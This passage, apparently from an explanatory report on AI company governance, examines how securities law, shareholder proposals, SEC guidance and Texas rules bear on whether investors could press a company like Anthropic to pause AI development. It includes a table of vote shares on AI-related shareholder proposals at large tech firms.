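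The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it could not guarantee it would achieve its purpose. This disclosure protects the company whether or not it pauses. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic good reason to be honest about a pause but very little reason to pause.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

A *shareholder proposal* is a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory. At the big listed AI companies, shareholders have mainly used them to request reports or closer board oversight.

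| Company and meeting | Request | Share of votes | Without founders' votes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation risks | 21% | About 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI risks | 10% | About 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation risks | 17% | About half |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation risks | 18% | More than 40% |
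| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains AI training data | 36% | About 36% |

The estimates assume that the founders voted against each proposal. Founders' shares explain most of the gap between the two columns at Meta and Alphabet. At Anthropic, where the founders have about 56% of general votes, a proposal could win nearly every other shareholder's support and still fail, so the vote excluding founders would be more informative.

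Large institutions also press companies in private meetings. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its expectations on AI in 2023, asking boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how their companies use it and manage the risks. In 2024 the fund and the British asset manager Legal & General backed a proposal for more openness about AI at Apple, which won about 37% of the vote. None of these requests was for a pause, though they would make it easier for investors to see whether a board had considered one.

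In February 2025, SEC staff gave companies more room to exclude shareholder proposals on the grounds that a topic was ordinary business or not important enough to the particular company. In November 2025, the staff stopped ruling on most disputes over exclusion for the season ending in September 2026. Shareholders could still sue over an excluded proposal, but few small shareholders can afford to.

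The SEC also tightened its guidance for investors that own more than 5% of a company. If they threaten to vote against directors unless the company changes course, they may have to file more detailed reports. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies after the change. The guidance could equally discourage investors from demanding a halt or faster releases.

Since September 2025, Texas has allowed qualifying listed companies to require that shareholders who make a proposal own $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes for six months, and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. These rules could apply to SpaceX but not to Anthropic. The federal minimum at Anthropic is $25,000 of voting stock held for one year, or a smaller amount held for longer. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares in its listing would not qualify until November 2027, probably too late for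 that year's annual meeting.

None of the five proposals in the table asked a company to stop training or withhold a model. The closest precedent is a May 2019 proposal that asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition technology to governments unless its board concluded, after an independent evaluation, that the technology did not contribute to human rights violations. It received 2.4% of votes, compared with about 27% for a separate proposal asking for a study of the risks. Amazon suspended police use of the technology in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence.
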